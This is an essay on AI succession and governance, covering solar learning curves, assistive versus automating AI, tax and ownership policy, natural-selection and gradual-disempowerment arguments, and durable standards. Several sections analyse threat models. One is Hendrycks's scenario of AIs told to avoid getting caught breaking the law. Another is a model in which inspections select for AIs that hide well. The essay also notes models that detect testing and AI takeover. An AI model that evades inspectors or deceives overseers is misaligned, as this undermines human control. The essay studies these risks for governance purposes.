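Early doublings of solar capacity are cheap because so few panels exist. If the world has one megawatt of panels at $100 a watt, a second megawatt costs at most $100 million. Ten doublings later, the next doubling costs up to $11 billion. A few governments could therefore start the process with modest budgets, although Germany's electricity customers eventually paid on the order of €100 billion.

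The 20% rule doesn't prove that buying panels made them cheaper, since the technology was improving over the same years anyway. Gregory Nemet found in 2006 that bigger factories and more efficient panels explained much of the fall in cost up to 2001, and that manufacturing experience explained little of the growth in factory size or the gains in efficiency. In 2018, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik broke the cost of a panel down into factors, such as silicon and factory size, and estimated why each had changed between 1980 and 2012. They credited policies that enlarged the market with about 60% of the fall in cost. That figure depends on a guess about how many panels people would have bought without the policies, but it makes it hard to argue that solar power would have become cheap as quickly without them.

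Renewables supply about a third of the world's electricity. Drago overstates this as close to half, which is roughly their share of generating capacity. The world also burned a record amount of coal in 2024. A cheap substitute can limit a danger that grows with how much a technology is used, but it doesn't remove the rejected technology.

### Why AI is a harder case

Solar panels and coal plants produce the same product, electricity. But an AI that assists a worker is a different product from one that replaces the worker, and many buyers will prefer the replacement.

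Suppose an autonomous system handles an insurance claim for $5, while a clerk with an AI assistant handles it for $25, of which $20 pays for the clerk's time. If AI becomes 90% cheaper, the autonomous system costs 50 cents and the assisted clerk costs $20.50. The assisted clerk is then cheaper than before but much less competitive. A subsidy for assisted work would have to be permanent, unless the clerk adds something customers will pay for.

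Chess gives some reason to doubt that people will keep improving on what machines can do alone. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a chess program could beat the best programs playing without human help. As the programs improved, the human partner stopped being much help.

Drago thinks assistive AI can keep up with AI that automates jobs for a long time. He argues that more people want help at work than there are companies trying to automate jobs, so developers of assistants will get more feedback and improve their products faster. But both kinds of product run on the same chips and often on the same models, so much of what developers learn from selling assistants will also make automation cheaper. He argues more convincingly that the market for assistive AI could shrink if automation comes first, because people buy tools that keep them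 employed while they still have wages.

Governments already have some influence over what kind of successors appear, through taxes. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of at least 25%, and equipment and software at only about 5%. A company may replace a worker with a slightly worse machine because the lower tax makes up the difference. Taxing both at the same rate would not save the clerk's job in the example, but it would protect jobs where people and machines are close competitors.

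*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) gives a reason to care about this choice even if replacing workers is cheaper. Institutions need people who understand their systems well enough to repair and govern them, and an employer that cuts staff to save money may lose those people. The employer bears only part of the harm from losing their knowledge, which is the usual argument for a tax or a rule.

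### Values, ownership and legal standing

Developers also choose what values to train into their systems. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models, in which it describes the character it tries to give them and asks them not to undermine human oversight. A government could require such documents and test whether models follow them, though some models can detect when they are being tested.

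Governments could also influence who owns AI and who gets the income from it. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, proposes a levy on tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. It argues that governments should pass the tax early, because once most of their revenue comes from AI companies, they will have less reason to look after citizens, as in states that depend on oil revenue. But the paper wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many citizens there are well off but have little say in how their countries are run, which may be a better warning about AI.

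Drago proposes spreading ownership by helping small groups run cheap models on their own machines, and by giving each person an AI that works only for them. This would make it harder for a few companies to take control, but it would also make a later halt much harder to enforce, because there would be far more computers to inspect.

Governments can also choose what legal standing to give AI. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny it legal personhood. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies with human owners through which AI agents could hold assets and be held liable for harm. The paper responds to the objection that A-corps would hasten a future in which AIs control much of the economy by arguing that AI will become an important part of the economy anyway. The owner would have a good reason to stop an agent from spending the company's money on its own goals, which is a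 useful check as long as the owner can follow what the agent is doing.

### Should human enhancement come first?

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI and use the time to make people intelligent enough to build it safely. Enhanced humans would still have human bodies and childhoods, so their motives would probably be easier to understand than a machine's.

One of the best objections comes from Yudkowsky himself. In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, he compared enhancing the brain to turning a living bird into a jumbo jet, one small change at a time, without killing the bird or making it very uncomfortable. He argued that building the jet from scratch would be easier, and that the jet could then help upgrade the bird. This engineering objection still stands, even though he now prefers enhancement, probably because he has become far more pessimistic about making AI safe.

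Embryo selection offers only a small gain today, and someone selected as an embryo this year won't be doing research until the 2050s. A fixed cap on training compute would probably fail long before then. Putting enhancement first would therefore require either a much stronger halt or an enhancement method that works on adults, which nobody has demonstrated.

Smarter researchers might speed up dangerous AI as well as safe AI. The result could still be succession, though many opponents of AI might accept enhanced humans as successors.

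### Choosing a successor or refusing one

Sutton believes succession will happen, but he cares how it happens. In his interview with Patel, he said that change should be voluntary and not "imposed on people". Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with their children, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone could agree on. He thinks it is somewhat aggressive to insist that the distant future go the way one wants, and would prefer people to work on their own local goals.

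Voluntary change is an appealing standard, but it is hard to apply to a whole society. Each lawyer in a firm might gladly accept an AI assistant, and the firm might then need only half as many lawyers. Those who lost their jobs would have agreed to the assistant but not to the layoffs. Sutton's own argument also doesn't require the most intelligent agents to ask permission before they gain power.

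In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of his podcast, Daniel Faggella asks which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". He calls a being a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. He thinks it should be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities.

Faggella's standard would rule out the specialised modules in Bostrom's first scenario if they weren't conscious, however productive they were. But scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and a language model can produce claims that it is conscious because it was trained on what people write about consciousness. A regulator therefore could not yet use the standard to license successors.

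In the same episode, Hanson argues that a successor must above all be adaptive. He warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt and that a more adaptive civilisation will probably replace the present one. If he is right, a worthy successor will last only if it can also compete.

Drago, Aguirre and Kulveit reject the idea of choosing a successor and want to steer AI so that people stay in charge. They could still support many of the measures Faggella does, such as slower development and more research on how AI systems work. But if a system passed every test, Faggella might hand over control to it, while they would keep it as a tool.

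### Does natural selection undo the choice?

Even if governance steers the first generation of AI well, competition might then replace it with something worse. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the best-known version of this argument. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance between generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many versions, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

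Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI writes advertisements. After a year without mistakes, the company stops checking the work. Later it lets the AI plan whole campaigns, and gives it a bank account and the power to hire people. A less scrupulous company tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, instead of not to break it. That AI has more options, so it does slightly better, and other companies copy the approach. He concludes that even if some developers build safe systems, less careful developers will outcompete them.

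In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks offers only verbal arguments when biology and economics are full of formal models. Even a very simple model helps. Suppose 1% of the AI agents in an industry break rules when it pays, and these agents spread 10% faster per generation than the honest ones. Their share reaches half after

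ln(99)/ln(1.1) ≈ 48 generations

That takes 24 years if a generation lasts six months, as it roughly does for today's flagship models, and seven weeks if AIs redesign themselves every day.

If inspectors find and shut down a fraction d of the rule-breakers in each generation, the rule-breakers lose ground whenever 1.1 × (1 − d) is less than 1. The inspectors therefore need to catch only a little over 9% of them each time, which seems achievable. But some rule-breakers will hide better than others. If inspectors catch only 5% of the good hiders, those will keep spreading, and the inspections will have selected for AIs that are hard to catch. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on whether inspectors can improve as fast as the AIs they inspect.

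The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compared AI evolution to dog breeding in the Foresight Institute talk, thinks Hendrycks has the wrong kind of evolution in mind. Hendrycks expects selection to give AI the drives of evolved creatures, such as dominance and self-preservation. *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply by Boudry and Friederich, argues that wild animals have these drives because nobody chose which of them would breed. But customers and developers choose which AIs to copy, and most of them don't want one that fights its owner. In his summary of the paper, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry explains that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is, so their agreement is some evidence for the argument.

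They are right that selection by people needn't produce wild animals, but people can select for harmful traits. Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers liked the look, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. Companies that select AIs for profit may get ones that deceive regulators and customers, even if no AI has a drive to dominate. Boudry repeats his warning about unsupervised evolution in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Supervision becomes harder as companies hand the design of new models to existing ones.

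Hendrycks doesn't consider the outcome inevitable. He suggests giving AIs better motives, inspecting their internal workings, regulating them, and building a coalition of AIs that restrains the others.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI seeks power or disobeys. They argue that economies and governments serve people both because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because people are needed to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could neglect its citizens' schools and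 still be rich, and it wouldn't need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

The obvious remedies can make people more dependent. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, citizens rely completely on the government, while the government hardly relies on them. Expecting automation can also make it happen sooner, because students won't spend years learning a job that may disappear, and employers then have fewer skilled people to hire. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process. They recommend measuring it, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, and they look for ways to limit AI's influence and strengthen human control.

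Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough. Wages may vanish, he says, but people will still own the companies and receive the income from capital. They won't need to let AIs own property to stay competitive, because they can let an AI invest their money without supervision and still keep the profits. If the leaders of the top countries and AI companies have honest and loyal AIs, those AIs will warn them before they lose control, and the leaders should be able to coordinate because there are only dozens of them. He thinks a takeover by AI or by a few people is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI.

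If Davidson is right, steering could prevent successors to humanity and still fail most people, who could lose nearly all their influence to a human tyranny.

Davidson's argument assumes that owners will keep control of what they own. British laws still need the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. An owner whose AI makes every decision could end up in a similar position, approving whatever it recommends. But British kings lost their power only after a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which supports his view that powerful people notice when they are losing control and resist.

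Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects resistance from everyone else as well. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People form movements, change their minds and fight over new technology, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major upheaval before it arrives. Voters' opposition to data centres in the 2026 midterms is consistent with his view. But he doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and resistance can fail. In the 1810s, English textile workers smashed the machines that threatened their jobs, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to stop them.

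It also matters whether people can take back decisions they have handed to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right to switch off an AI system long after it has lost any workable alternative. A hospital that has used AI to schedule operations for ten years may have nobody left who can do it by hand. Regulators could require such organisations to keep trained staff and a backup system, and to practise switching over. The drills would cost money every year, but banks and power companies already pay for similar precautions.

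### When early choices last

An attempt to fix the values of AI permanently might be less durable than a procedure for revising them, if national constitutions are a guide. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in 2009 that national constitutions written since 1789 typically last about nineteen years. Those that were easier to amend, and that more groups had helped to write, tended to last longer. The American constitution has survived since 1789 partly because people have been able to change it.

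Norway shows that institutions established early can also withstand a large influx of new money. It had been a democracy for generations when companies found oil off its coast in 1969. The government taxed the oil heavily and later put the revenue into a public fund, and politicians still had to win elections. Several countries that were ruled by a king or a dictator when they found oil never became democracies. Norway is one small country, but it supports the case for deciding who will benefit from AI before most of the money arrives.

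Technical standards can survive when a competitor is better. In the 1840s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel ran trains on rails seven feet apart, and in trials they were faster than trains on the narrower gauge that most British railways used. But Brunel's trains couldn't run on other companies' lines. Parliament required the narrower gauge for most new railways in 1846, and Brunel's company converted the last of its track in 1892. More than half of the world's railways now use the narrower gauge.

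Early support can also entrench a poor design. *Unlocking Clean Energy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that American military and regulatory policy made light-water reactors dominant, so newer and possibly safer designs faced nearly insurmountable barriers. It warns that the same could happen with solar panels.

AI agents might keep to a standard, as railways keep to a common gauge, if breaking it lost them most of their customers. For example, banks could refuse to process payments for any agent that lacked a registered human owner and a working off switch. Even if an unregistered agent were 10% more productive, it would have trouble getting paid, so competition would favour agents that people can control. The rule would fail if enough banks abroad ignored it, or if agents could easily hire people to pose as their owners.

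Voters can demand rules like this today because companies and governments need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. Davidson would mostly wait, since the problem will be easier to understand once it begins and better AI could help solve it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will have less power to do anything about the problem by then.
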